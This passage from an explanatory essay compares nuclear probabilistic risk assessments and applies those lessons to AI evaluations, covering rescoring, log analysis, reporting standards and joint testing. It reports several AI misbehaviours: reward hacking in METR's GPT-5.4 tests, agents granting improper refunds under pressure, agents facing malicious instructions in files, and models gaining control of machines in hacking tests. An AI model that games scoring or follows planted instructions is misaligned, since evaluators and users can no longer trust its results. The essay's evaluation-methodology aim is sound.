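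The EPR, a pressurized-water reactor, has separate PRAs for the plants at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, and for the British and US versions of the design. Safety organisations from the four countries compared these PRAs through the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP), in which regulators share their reviews of new reactors. *Insights from PSA Comparison in Evaluation of EPR Designs* (Julin, Lehto and colleagues, 2014) reports early results, and MDEP's *Limited Comparison of EPR Probabilistic Safety Assessment (PSA)* (2017) gives a fuller account.

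The table gives the 2014 figures in core damage accidents per 10 million years of operation. The totals range from 3.0 to 6.2, or 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

| Cause | Flamanville | Olkiluoto | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power | 1.40 | 1.33 | 2.97 | 1.23 |
| Loss of coolant, all break sizes | 0.57 | 0.71 | 1.06 | 0.45 |
| Medium breaks (included above) | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.092 | 0.0091 |
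| Reactor fails to shut down | 1.00 | in other rows | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Planned shutdowns | – | 1.18 | – | – |
| Other causes | 1.80 | 1.62 | 1.95 | 1.21 |
| Total | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.0 |

The highest total is only about twice the lowest, but medium breaks contribute about 40 times as much in the French PRA as in the US one.

The four PRAs describe slightly different objects. The French and Finnish ones date from around 2010, when both plants were under construction, and the US one is a 2013 revision for a design still under review. The British column is for a planned plant at Hinkley Point C. MDEP instead used an older PRA of the general British design, in which the total is 5.3 and lost grid power contributes 1.5, half the Hinkley figure. The British result for the rupture of a single steam generator tube rose 28-fold between the two versions, after a correction to the model.

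The matching totals for Flamanville and Olkiluoto are partly a coincidence. Olkiluoto's 4.8 includes 1.2 from accidents that can happen only during a planned shutdown, a category that the other PRAs do not have. Without that category, Olkiluoto's total would be about 3.7.

For lost grid power, the detailed comparison gives both plants the same total, 1.3. The totals don't show that about three-quarters of the French figure comes from long outages, while more than four-fifths of the Finnish figure comes from outages of under two hours. They also don't show that the PRAs use different success criteria for this accident. Low-pressure pumps are enough for feed-and-bleed cooling only in the US PRA, and in the French PRA operators can start the backup diesel generators only after all the main ones have failed.

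Agreement between these PRAs is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies, because the US analysts built on the Finnish PRA and the British analysts built on the other three. All four PRAs assume that no single cause can disable both the main and the backup diesels, and the loss of all six diesels is one of the main routes to core damage. If that assumption is wrong, all four results are too low.

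### A visible difference that did not explain the gap

After a medium break, the steam generators may have to cool the reactor and lower its pressure so that the safety pumps can inject water. The US PRA required all four steam generators for this, and the others required one. This may not be the only difference between them.

But a stricter requirement should by itself have raised the US result, which was by far the lowest. The US criterion was looser about feedwater, requiring no extra when all four generators were in use. Julin and colleagues point out that the criteria need not conflict, since the plants might reach the same goal by different means. The US analysts later reduced their requirement to one generator, still without extra feedwater.

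Julin and colleagues attribute the 40-fold gap mainly to differences in the medium-break frequencies used in the PRAs. The British and US analysts took their frequencies from one US study, while the French and Finnish analysts relied on work from France and Germany. The next table uses MDEP's frequencies. The last row shows the frequency of core damage from medium breaks divided by the frequency of the breaks.

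| | Olkiluoto | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break area that counts as medium | 20–100 cm² | 45–180 cm² | 45–180 cm² |
| Medium breaks per million years | 150 | 16 | 14.4 |
| Resulting core damage accidents per billion years | 31 | 9.2 | 0.91 |
| Chance that a medium break leads to core damage | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 16,000 |

The table leaves out the French PRA because it classifies breaks differently. MDEP matched a class labeled "small" in the French PRA to medium breaks in the others.

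Olkiluoto's result is 34 times the US one because medium breaks are about 10 times as frequent in the Finnish PRA and each is about 3.3 times as likely to damage the core. Part of the difference in frequency comes from how breaks are classified, since those of 20 to 45 cm² count as medium in Finland but small in the UK and the US. In the French PRA, breaks of that size are as frequent as those of 45 to 120 cm². If the same were true of Olkiluoto, counting them as small would cut the difference in frequency from about tenfold to fivefold.

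A simpler mapping avoids the boundary by comparing coolant losses of every size. On that basis, the 40-fold range shrinks to about 2.4-fold, and the UK has the highest figure.

Frequency does not explain the gap between the UK and US results, however. The British result is ten times the US one, although both PRAs use about the same frequency for medium breaks. Julin and colleagues describe the chance of core damage after a medium break as similar in all four PRAs, but the published figures imply a ninefold difference between these two. The British PRA uses a higher failure probability for the digital system that starts the safety pumps, which may be one reason. MDEP also warns that the US definition of a medium break may have changed since the comparison.

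### Changing one thing at a time

Julin and colleagues excluded the supporting calculations from their study, so they could list differences in criteria but could not measure the effect of each. Measuring those effects requires re-running a model.

The NRC did this while testing a new safety indicator at 20 reactors, because its models of those plants disagreed with the owners' PRAs. According to slides from 2004, analysts grouped the main differences at each plant into three to seven categories, such as AC power or relief valves. For each category they prepared a *change set*, a list of inputs to switch from one side's values to the other's, and re-ran the NRC's model with one change set at a time.

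NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results* (2005) reports the results for the 11 models that cover these reactors. The largest disagreement was over Braidwood, where the NRC's model gave 9.40 core damage accidents per 100,000 years and the owner's gave 3.01. The analysts first adjusted the NRC's model until it gave 3.35, close to the owner's figure. They then restored the NRC's usual inputs one category at a time.

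The last column of the table shows the new indicator for one system, auxiliary feedwater, the backup water supply to the steam generators. The indicator estimates how much the system's recent performance has raised the core damage frequency. It was high at Braidwood 1 because a diesel-driven pump had failed three times in three years.

| NRC inputs restored | Core damage accidents per 100,000 years | Feedwater indicator, per million years |
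|---|---|---|
| None | 3.35 | 2.6 |
| Relief valves (two needed instead of one) | 6.09 | 15.7 |
| DC power | 3.79 | 4.7 |
| Loss-of-coolant accidents | 2.64 | 2.5 |
| High-pressure injection | 3.17 | 2.1 |
| Auxiliary feedwater | 2.93 | 1.5 |
| Cooling-water systems | 6.76 | 3.4 |
| Normal heat removal | 3.98 | 4.2 |
| All seven | – | 37.7 |

The inputs for the cooling-water systems had the largest effect on the core damage frequency. The number of relief valves, also at issue in the dispute over Surry, had by far the largest effect on the feedwater indicator and was the only category that by itself moved Braidwood 1 into a more serious colour band. The explanation for a gap therefore depends on which number people are comparing. It also depends on the plant, since the relief-valve criterion had no large effect at any other plant in the trial.

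Before the adjustments, the NRC's core damage frequencies ranged from 0.60 to 3.12 times the owners', with an average of 1.63. Afterwards they ranged from 0.67 to 1.44 times, with an average of 1.12. The closer agreement shows that the analysts had found most of the causes of the differences, but not which side was right. The NRC had used some failure rates and success criteria that its own guidelines did not allow in order to match the owners. In other cases, the owners had changed their PRAs instead.

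The NRC concluded that the large gaps came mainly from major inputs such as success criteria and accident frequencies, while twofold or threefold differences in the failure rates of individual components mattered much less. *Comparison of Novovoronezh Unit 5 NPP and South Ukraine Unit 1 NPP* (2002) similarly found that most of the major differences between the PRAs of these two Soviet-designed reactors came from assumptions and engineering judgement, such as whether debris would clog the sump that collects leaked coolant.

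### When the order changes the answer

Restoring the seven categories separately changes Braidwood's feedwater indicator by amounts that add up to 16.1. Restoring them together raises it by 35.1, more than twice as much. The differences amplify one another because each feedwater failure matters more when feed-and-bleed cooling is less likely to work.

The same thing happens in a calculation with only two inputs. Let

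risk = f × q

where f is how often an accident starts each year and q is the chance that it leads to damage. Assessor 1 uses f = 0.01 and q = 0.001, for a risk of 1 × 10⁻⁵. Assessor 2 uses f = 0.003 and q = 0.02, for a risk of 6 × 10⁻⁵. To explain the gap of 5 × 10⁻⁵, an analyst starts from Assessor 1's figures and switches to Assessor 2's, one input at a time.

| Order | Effect of q | Effect of f | Total |
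|---|---|---|---|
| q first | +19.0 × 10⁻⁵ | −14.0 × 10⁻⁵ | +5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| f first | +5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | −0.7 × 10⁻⁵ | +5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Average | +12.35 × 10⁻⁵ | −7.35 × 10⁻⁵ | +5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

As in the practice network example, both orders are valid, but an analyst who reports only one can make the disagreement about q look more than three times as important as it would under the other.

Averaging over all possible orders removes the arbitrary choice, and the effects still add up to the whole gap. This takes more computing. Seven categories have 5,040 orders, but the analyst needs only 128 runs of the model, one for each combination of inputs.

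For a simple product, logarithms are easier. Assessor 2's q is 20 times Assessor 1's, and the f is 0.3 times, so

log(6) = log(20) + log(0.3)

and the order no longer matters. On this scale, frequency accounts for about two-thirds of the 34-fold gap between Olkiluoto and the US. The method works less well for a whole PRA, which adds up thousands of products, so an analyst would have to apply it to one accident sequence at a time.

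### Six models of one plant

When PRAs cover different plants, it is hard to tell whether their results differ because of the plants or because of the analysts' methods. To separate the two, *Insights into PRA Methodologies* (Gallagher, Lofgren and colleagues, 1984), an early comparison of six PRAs, examined how each plant's results would have changed under a simpler baseline method, for 20 topics that included success criteria.

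Another solution is to have several teams model the same plant. *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which six organisations each modelled a simplified, fictional plant. They concentrated on its digital protection system, the computers that detect trouble and start the safety equipment. All six considered the same accident, a loss of the main water supply to the steam generators, and used the same component failure rates and a shared model of the pumps and valves. Their models of the whole plant still ranged from 64 to 5,857 *basic events*, the individual failures at the bottom of a fault tree.

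The core damage frequencies ranged from 6.28 to 7.78 per 100,000 years, a spread of 24%, and the amount of detail made no significant difference. But the first results had shown "extreme variability" because the teams had made different choices about which components could fail together from a single cause. They agreed on common groups of these components before producing the final figures. The close agreement is therefore evidence of what competent teams can achieve once they have settled their definitions.

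The comparison also exposed mistakes, including confusing failures per hour with failures per day. After the teams corrected these, they could trace every remaining difference to an assumption, a parameter or a workaround. For example, no team's software could handle all the ways 16 identical input modules might fail together, so two teams treated any joint failure of four or more as a failure of all 16. This made the modules' contribution to risk about ten times as large as in the other models. The teams also read one instruction differently. Five applied the given probability of a software failure to each module, while the sixth divided it among the modules.

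Even the 24% spread understates how much the models differed. In a further test, the teams assumed that nothing could disable both halves of the protection system at once. This cut the chance of the reactor's shutdown signal failing by a factor of about 1,000, but it lowered the core damage frequencies only to between 5.08 and 5.10. Nearly all of that remainder came from the pumps and valves, which the teams had modelled together. Subtracting the remainder from the original frequencies leaves between 1.2 and 2.7 for failures that affect both halves of the protection system. The teams had modelled these failures separately, and their results differed by more than a factor of two.

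### The claim of 800-fold gaps

*Atomic Speedometers* (Lochbaum, 2015), a presentation for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, reports the largest published differences between plant owners' risk estimates and the NRC's. The risk calculated with the NRC's model was twice the result of the owner's PRA in the closest case and nearly 800 times in the most extreme. Lochbaum concluded that results this far apart cannot support decisions about risk.

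Applying the five steps shows that the claim mixes two different quantities. The speed limit in the analogy is the NRC's goal for a plant's total core damage frequency, but the figures Lochbaum compared are increases in that frequency caused by particular faults. In the NRC's pilot study, the models' figures for whole plants differed by no more than about threefold, even before the analysts reconciled the models.

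Differences in scope matter too. Three of the four largest gaps in Lochbaum's list, at about 38-fold, 40-fold and 780-fold, concern flood protection, which the comparisons of internal events leave out. The other concerns a faulty valve at Browns Ferry, which is listed twice, under "high" and "low", with gaps of about 4-fold and 100-fold. Half of the 12 entries show a gap of about sevenfold or less. Lochbaum gives no dates or versions for the models, and the NRC revised its own models during the 15 years that the findings span.

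His choice of cases also favors gaps in which the NRC's estimate is higher. He included only faults that the NRC had placed in its two most serious categories, which excluded any fault that the owner considered serious but the NRC did not. The NRC's estimate is higher in all 12 cases. Among the 11 pilot models, which nobody had selected for a high NRC estimate, the owner's total was higher in two.

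The gaps are still real. At Braidwood, where the two totals differed about threefold, the NRC's original model made the diesel-driven feedwater pump about 14 times as important to safety as the owner's PRA did. Restoring the relief-valve criterion alone produced a sixfold gap. Models that differ little on a plant's total risk can therefore differ greatly on a single fault, and the NRC uses the models to help decide how seriously to treat faults. Lochbaum's list is fair evidence that the two sides have disagreed widely over serious findings, but poor evidence that they disagree 800-fold about the safety of a plant.

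### Rescoring under a stricter or different rule

AI evaluators with good records can often change a criterion without repeating the test. This is easiest when the two criteria are *nested*, meaning that every attempt that meets the stricter one also meets the looser one. In the practice network example, a model cannot copy the protected file without first gaining control of a machine. Then

P(strict) = P(loose) × P(strict, given loose)

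Evaluators can estimate the last term by *double-scoring*, which means applying both criteria to the same sample of attempts. Suppose a team made 2,000 attempts and recorded only whether the model gained control of a machine, which it did in 800 of them, or 40%. The team checks a random 100 of those 800 and finds that the model copied the file in 30. The estimate for copying the file is 0.40 × 0.30 = 12%, with a 95% margin of about 4 percentage points either way. The other 1,200 attempts need no checking because they cannot have met the stricter criterion. Checking 100 attempts drawn from all 2,000 would take the same work but give a margin of about 6 points.

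The share of runs meeting the looser criterion that also meet the stricter one may differ between tests. In Anthropic's Firefox test, about 86% of the runs in which Claude Mythos Preview gained at least partial control also gained full control. In the repeat without the two most useful flaws, the share was 5%.

Other criteria overlap without one containing the other. Compliance and harmful consequence are an example, because a response can also refuse a request and still let slip something dangerous. If a share a of responses meets criterion A and a share b meets criterion B, then

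max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

If one team finds that 40% of responses comply and another finds that 25% of the same responses could cause harm, then between 0% and 25% do both, and between 40% and 65% do at least one.

Double-scoring can narrow these limits, but the sample has to include failures. Suppose only the first team has results, and it finds that 30% of the compliant responses, or 12% of all responses, could cause harm. Any share of the 60% that did not comply could also be harmful, so the total could be anywhere from 12% to 72% until someone checks a sample of the noncompliant responses too. If the teams used different judges, they also need to correct for each judge's errors.

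### What the records have to contain

Rescoring depends on records that many evaluators do not publish. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a pass or a fail gives too little information about an agent that may have taken thousands of steps. They recommend keeping a *log* of everything the agent received, did and produced, along with what the judge saw, its rubric and its decision.

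Kirgis and colleagues tried this on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent looks up and changes bookings for a simulated customer while following the airline's policy. An agent passed a task only if it succeeded on all five attempts (all-of-K, with K = 5). The researchers began with tasks that almost every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones. AI judges then read the full logs without seeing the original verdicts, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

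Researchers found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an expected answer that contradicted the policy the agent had to follow, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. When they excluded these tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The two averages imply that the models scored only about 1.6% on the flawed tasks. Because the search for flaws had started partly from tasks with very low scores, removing the flawed tasks was almost bound to raise the average, so the justification for the higher figure has to come from the manual checks. The 40.0% covers only the 25 sound tasks, so it does not show how the models would do on repaired versions of the others, which might be harder or easier.

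The researchers also applied a second criterion to the same logs. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break company policy, and the researchers checked whether the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to do so as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had roughly equal scores on the original criterion.

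Different parts of a comparison need different records:

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Did both teams test the same system? | Model version, instructions, tools and limits |
| Would another criterion change the result? | Every step of each attempt |
| Did the judge make mistakes? | What the judge saw, its rubric and its decision |
| How would the score change with more attempts? | The result of each attempt at each task |

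A reader needs the full record of an attempt to tell whether a pass came from cheating, and the instructions to tell whether a shortcut broke the rules. Kirgis and colleagues note that missing information of this kind often blocks log analysis. The instructions may be hard to reconstruct, because parts of them can come from the test's designers, the software around the model and the model's developer.

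Reading long logs requires AI judges, which make mistakes, and going through millions of words repeatedly costs money that could pay for more runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than doing the task, and that reading a few logs closely is often worth more than extra runs. They also recommend checking the AI judge against human labels on logs that were not used to write its rubric.

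Developers may withhold logs to protect trade secrets and users' privacy, or to keep future models from training on the test. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details or giving access only to approved outside evaluators. Controlled access to the full logs is better for comparing two evaluations, because removing details can prevent some rescoring if the new criterion applies to the missing text.

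## Settling a disagreement

Rescoring and change sets can show that a gap comes mainly from, for example, the number of relief valves in the success criterion, but not how many valves the plant needs. How the teams can settle that question depends on whether they disagree about facts, wording or values.

### Facts, wording and values

More evidence can settle a factual disagreement. The NRC's model of Surry and the owner's PRA differed on whether one relief valve was enough to cool the core, and the MELCOR calculations gave an answer.

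To settle a disagreement about wording, teams need a shared definition. If one team counts fires as "internal events" and another does not, no simulation can show who is right, but the teams can agree to report fires separately.

Two teams may agree on a model's success rate and still disagree about whether its developer should release it, because they differ over what to tolerate or which mistake would be worse. When a disagreement is about values in this way, someone with the authority to decide, such as a regulator or the company's board, has to choose.

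To tell which kind of disagreement they have, the teams can imagine having unlimited data. If their numbers would then match, the dispute is factual. If the numbers would still differ because each team counts something different, giving the two quantities different names should end the argument. If the teams would agree on every number and still want to do different things, they disagree about values.

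Many disputes mix questions of fact, definition and value. Whether cladding always reaches 2,200 °F before rapid oxidation starts is a factual question. Calling that temperature "core damage" is a definition, and how much warning the definition should give is partly a value judgement. An engineer who wants more warning may argue for a lower temperature as if it were a question of fact. Definitions can also have consequences that make people reluctant to compromise. If a company has promised to add safeguards once its model "succeeds" at a task, the definition of success determines whether it has to add them.

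### Stated criteria and peer review

The US standard for PRAs deals with differences in success criteria by requiring analysts to state and justify the criteria they use. According to the NRC's summary of the 2009 edition, analysts must name the measurable surrogate they use for core damage and give a basis for it. They must also specify mission times and the success criteria for every safety function in every accident sequence. They may rely on expert judgement only where they lack the information or methods to do better.

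The standard doesn't prescribe a surrogate, so one analyst could choose 922 K and another 1,478 K, and both could comply if they justified their choices. A reader can at least see that the two core damage frequencies are based on different definitions of core damage. The NRC checked its own 2011 calculations against these requirements and acknowledged that it had not formally documented the sources of uncertainty in its modelling and that its discussion of MELCOR's limitations was weak.

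A peer review checks whether a PRA meets the standard. According to the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), reviewers examine whether the analysts chose suitable methods and applied them correctly, whether the assumptions are reasonable, and whether the model matches the plant as built and operated. They walk through the plant to confirm details such as which equipment a flood could reach, and compare the results with those of PRAs for similar plants.

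Reviewers may not assess work that they or their direct supervisors did or oversaw. They should also have done the kind of analysis they are reviewing, not just reviewed it. They write up their conclusions as "facts and observations" and call the more serious ones *findings*. The owner can ask an independent team to confirm that a finding is resolved. If the owner leaves a finding open, it has to assess whether the problem affects the decision it wants to use the PRA for.

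In return, NRC staff can concentrate on key assumptions and the problems the reviewers found, instead of reviewing the whole model in depth. Success criteria often need that attention. The NRC lists them, along with the choice of data and the modelling of human error, among the issues on which analysts have no consensus approach.

Peer review has worked least well where the standard gave reviewers no requirements to check against. According to the NRC's *RG 1.200, Revision 3 Briefing for the ACRS Full Committee* (2020), the standard's 2009 edition neither defined newly developed methods nor set requirements for them. NRC staff lost confidence that reviewers could judge such methods adequately, and the agency has since endorsed requirements for them. Follow-up was also weak for years. An NRC (2014) working group noted that there was no explicit guidance on how to close a finding. The NRC also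 reports that some reviewers' qualifications have occasionally been questioned.

### Reporting standards for AI evaluations

AI developers have no equivalent of this system, but STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, partly overlaps with it. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and elsewhere, and drew up a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. Developers are expected to state which results would show that a model has a dangerous capability or lacks it, how they graded the answers, which version of the model they tested, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results mean. A developer can withhold sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body that vouches for them in the report.

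STREAM covers only the reporting, so a developer could meet every item while describing a poor test. A PRA peer reviewer would also examine the analysis.

The follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), applied the checklist to reports from three developers. All three developers had used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with problems in laboratory procedures, but they ran and reported it differently.

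| Model report | Answer format | Labelled margins of error | Human expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | Pick the one correct answer | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Pick every correct answer | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pick the one correct answer | Yes | No |

The answer format can decide whether a new model looks more capable than an old one. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test created by SecureBio. SecureBio later ran both models in the test's harder format, where a model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1.

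The harder format resembles an all-of-K count. If each question had five statements to judge and a model's errors were independent, a model that judged about 85% of statements correctly would get 44% of questions completely right, and one that judged about 81% correctly would get 35%. SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report, so OpenAI had not ignored a rule.

Even a careful comparison can mix the two formats. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores to Google DeepMind's results to make them easier to interpret, but the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test and Gemini had taken the easier one. Reed and colleagues noted this in a caption, but a reader who missed it could conclude too quickly that the model had beaten the experts.

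None of the three reports gave an example question, fully described how the developer had tried to get the model's best performance, or specified what evidence would overturn its conclusions. The last omission matters most for settling a disagreement, because a sceptic can't design a test to change the developer's mind without knowing what evidence would change it.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators first state which claim their test supports: what a model can do at its best, how it compares with another model, or how well its safeguards hold. Each claim calls for a different *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. A comparison requires the same harness, or the same fixed set of harnesses, for every model, but this may understate what one model could do with better software.

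OpenAI also wants evaluators to report the budget, the number of attempts and anything that might have distorted the score. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the first estimate of the model's time horizon was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate was about 6 hours. Reporting both figures shows readers how much the estimate depends on what counts as cheating.

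OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models, so its guidance warrants caution. OpenAI asks evaluators to include at least one baseline run with Codex, its own coding agent. This is reasonable because many customers use the model through Codex, but evaluators should be free to choose another harness and explain why. The guidance also does not specify how to test whether a model is inclined to misbehave.

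### Expert panels

Some factual questions can't be tested in practice. For example, finding out how often strong earthquakes shake a reactor in the eastern United States could take 100,000 years of observation. In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, and EPRI each asked experts to help estimate earthquake hazards at the same nuclear sites. The studies' mean estimates were often far apart, although their medians were closer.

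Both studies estimated the same quantity, the yearly chance that shaking at a site would exceed a given strength, so the dispute was not about success criteria. The studies differed in what their experts believed and in how the organisers collected and combined those beliefs.

One unusual opinion can greatly change a mean. Suppose five experts estimate that a certain level of shaking occurs 1, 1, 2, 2 and 50 times per million years. The median is 2, but the mean is 11.2. Without the last expert, the mean would be 1.5. An organiser therefore needs to find out whether that expert knows something the others don't or has misunderstood the question.

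The NRC, EPRI and the US Department of Energy set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better process. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997), Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues concluded that many of the main pitfalls were procedural rather than technical. Their process has four levels, from a small team that reviews the literature to a large panel that holds a series of workshops.

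At the higher levels, the participants have separate roles. Some specialists present data, and *proponents* argue for particular models of how earthquakes occur and how shaking spreads. *Evaluators* question both groups and judge how well the evidence supports each model, setting aside any model they favoured. Peer reviewers follow the work from the beginning, so they can object while there is still time to change it. The result is a weighted range of estimates that should reflect the full spread of informed opinion. The experts should agree that this range is fair, but they don't have to agree on one number.

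A full study can take years and still end in a dispute. Switzerland's PEGASOS project, completed in 2004, used the highest level of study to estimate earthquake hazards at the country's nuclear plants. Klügel (2005), who worked for one of the plants, argued that the method had produced unrealistically high estimates, and the plants' owners later paid for a refinement project.

Separating advocates from evaluators would also work well in disputes about AI, as would having reviewers present from the start. A panel could estimate how likely an attacker is to be caught, or how often a plant's crew would fail to refill a tank. But a panel can't reconcile two criteria by averaging their results. If one team reports that a model gains control of a first machine in 40% of runs and another reports that the model copies the file in 12%, the average of 26% isn't the success rate under either criterion.

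### Joint testing

In joint testing, several organisations test the same model and compare their work in detail. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, has run three such exercises. In the first, in late 2024, institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They used general benchmarks rather than dangerous tasks because they wanted to learn how to test together. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results.

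| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The institutes exchanged code and records of the model's answers, read them together, and traced the gap in mathematics to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much text they let the model write. After they corrected for these differences, the Singapore and US results were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The UK result was still 1.6 points below the US result, perhaps because the UK had shown the model different worked examples.

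The institutes did not correct the gap of almost ten points in reading comprehension because it came from differences in their instructions to the model, not from a mistake. The US team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams had used basic ones. The network concluded that the right amount of refinement depends on the purpose of the test. Basic instructions may show what a casual user would get, and refined ones come closer to what a determined user could get. The teams could see that they were estimating different things because they had kept careful records.

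A second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested agents and is reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In one part, institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Human annotators and two AI judges decided whether each model had acted safely.

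The institutes had to define a pass separately for each kind of task. If the user asked for something malicious, the agent passed only if it refused outright. If the request was harmless but the agent came across a malicious instruction in, say, a file, it failed if it refused the user's request. For vague or unexpectedly risky requests, an agent also failed if it couldn't use its tools. The overall pass rates averaged about 46% for one model and 23% for the other, but they don't show how often the agents did harm, because some of the failures were due to incompetence.

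Annotators also differed in how readily they marked a task "not applicable" when they could not tell whether the agent would have acted safely. Under the published formulas, such a task lowers the pass rate just as a failure does, but it is left out of the comparison with the AI judges. Two annotators who use the label differently could therefore report different pass rates for the same behaviour.

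Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Some disagreements were errors by the judges, who in one task classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Others arose because people and judges applied different criteria. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, people recorded a failure because it had partly complied, while some AI judges recorded a pass because it had not finished. People also found some tasks hard to classify, such as one that involved sending a doctor personal data that still identified the patient.

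The institutes first gave the AI judges instructions that listed only ways to fail, and later added definitions of a pass. They kept the AI verdicts off the annotators' main worksheet because of feedback from the second exercise. France also tried instructions that no longer asked the judge whether a request was malicious, since the testers already knew. For future exercises, Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on ambiguous tasks before scoring starts.

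In the other part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each task. They agreed on a baseline and then changed one setting at a time. Neither new instructions nor removing a single tool made a significant difference, but more randomness made one model worse. The choice of benchmark affected the results most.

The success criterion could have mattered just as much. On the easier benchmark, one model succeeded at least once and failed at least once on 45 of the 79 tasks, so its any-of-ten score would be 57 percentage points higher than its all-of-ten score. For the other model, the difference would be 49 points.

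### Agreeing on the deciding test

Joint testing works best when the participants have no stake in the result. Opponents who do have a stake can try *adversarial collaboration*, in which they design a study together and agree in advance what each result would mean. This makes it harder for the losing side to find fault with the test afterwards.

This approach would suit the dispute over whether Claude Mythos Preview finds many more software flaws than earlier models. Suppose the two sides agree to test it against an older model on equal terms, and to call it a major advance if it finds at least twice as many confirmed flaws. If the older model finds 20 flaws and the newer one 30, the ratio is 1.5, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 2.6 if the flaws are treated as independent. That range includes both no improvement and a doubling, so both sides could claim support. With 200 and 300 flaws,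 the interval would be about 1.3 to 1.8, so the newer model would be better but fall short of a doubling. The two sides therefore need to agree on the criterion, the size of the test, and what a result in between would mean.

Larger questions about AI are harder to test. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a similarly drastic collapse. The concerned group, all specialists in relevant fields, put the chance at 20%. The sceptics, mostly people with excellent records in forecasting contests, put it at 0.12%.

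Nobody could run a test that would settle the disagreement, so the participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the researchers estimated that the answer to even one of the best questions would narrow the gap between the groups by only about 5%, or one percentage point. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

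The project did help to locate the disagreement. The groups' different expectations about the years before 2030 explained little of it, and their longer-term expectations explained more. Part of it also depended on which outcomes counted. When the researchers asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics put the probability at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. But wording alone doesn't explain the dispute about 2100, since both groups had forecast the same event.

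Answering an agreed question can even widen a disagreement. In an invented example, a concerned forecaster thinks a warning sign has a 50% chance of appearing by 2030. They would put the chance of catastrophe at 30% if it appears and 10% if it doesn't, which averages to 20%. A sceptic gives the sign a 10% chance of appearing and would put the chance of catastrophe at 1% if it does and zero if it doesn't. Their estimates of catastrophe are now 19.9 points apart. The gap would grow to 29 points if the sign appeared, although both would be more worried, and shrink to 10 points if it didn't.

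### When everyone shares the mistake

An obvious objection to all this coordination is that a shared criterion can entrench a shared mistake. Suppose that two teams are trying to estimate θ, the quantity that matters. Each team's result also contains an error b that comes from their common method and an error of its own, e₁ or e₂. The difference between their results is

(θ + b + e₁) − (θ + b + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

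The shared error cancels out, so the teams could agree perfectly however large b is.

In the third joint exercise, the instructions for one hacking task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py". According to Seah and colleagues, this mistake made 4 of the 10 attempts fail. Another task needed a file from the internet that the test environment couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. The analysts found these faults by searching and reading the records of the attempts. Comparing the institutes' scores would not have revealed them, because any number of institutes could have run the same tasks and agreed on a score that was too low.

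The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events Handbook* (2010) tells analysts to check that they define core damage consistently, and notes that the agency's nuclear plant models defined it as the uncovering of the core. This shared definition made the models easy to compare. But in the NRC's later simulation of a broken steam generator tube at Surry, the core was uncovered almost three and a half hours before rapid oxidation began. The NRC switched to a temperature of 2,200 °F as its surrogate for core damage only after comparing several alternatives.

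When analysts compare their success criteria with those in the owner's PRA, the same handbook tells them to "Check the validity of similarities, and account for differences." Most people investigate only the differences, but the similarities need checking too because a match may only show that the NRC copied the owner's number.

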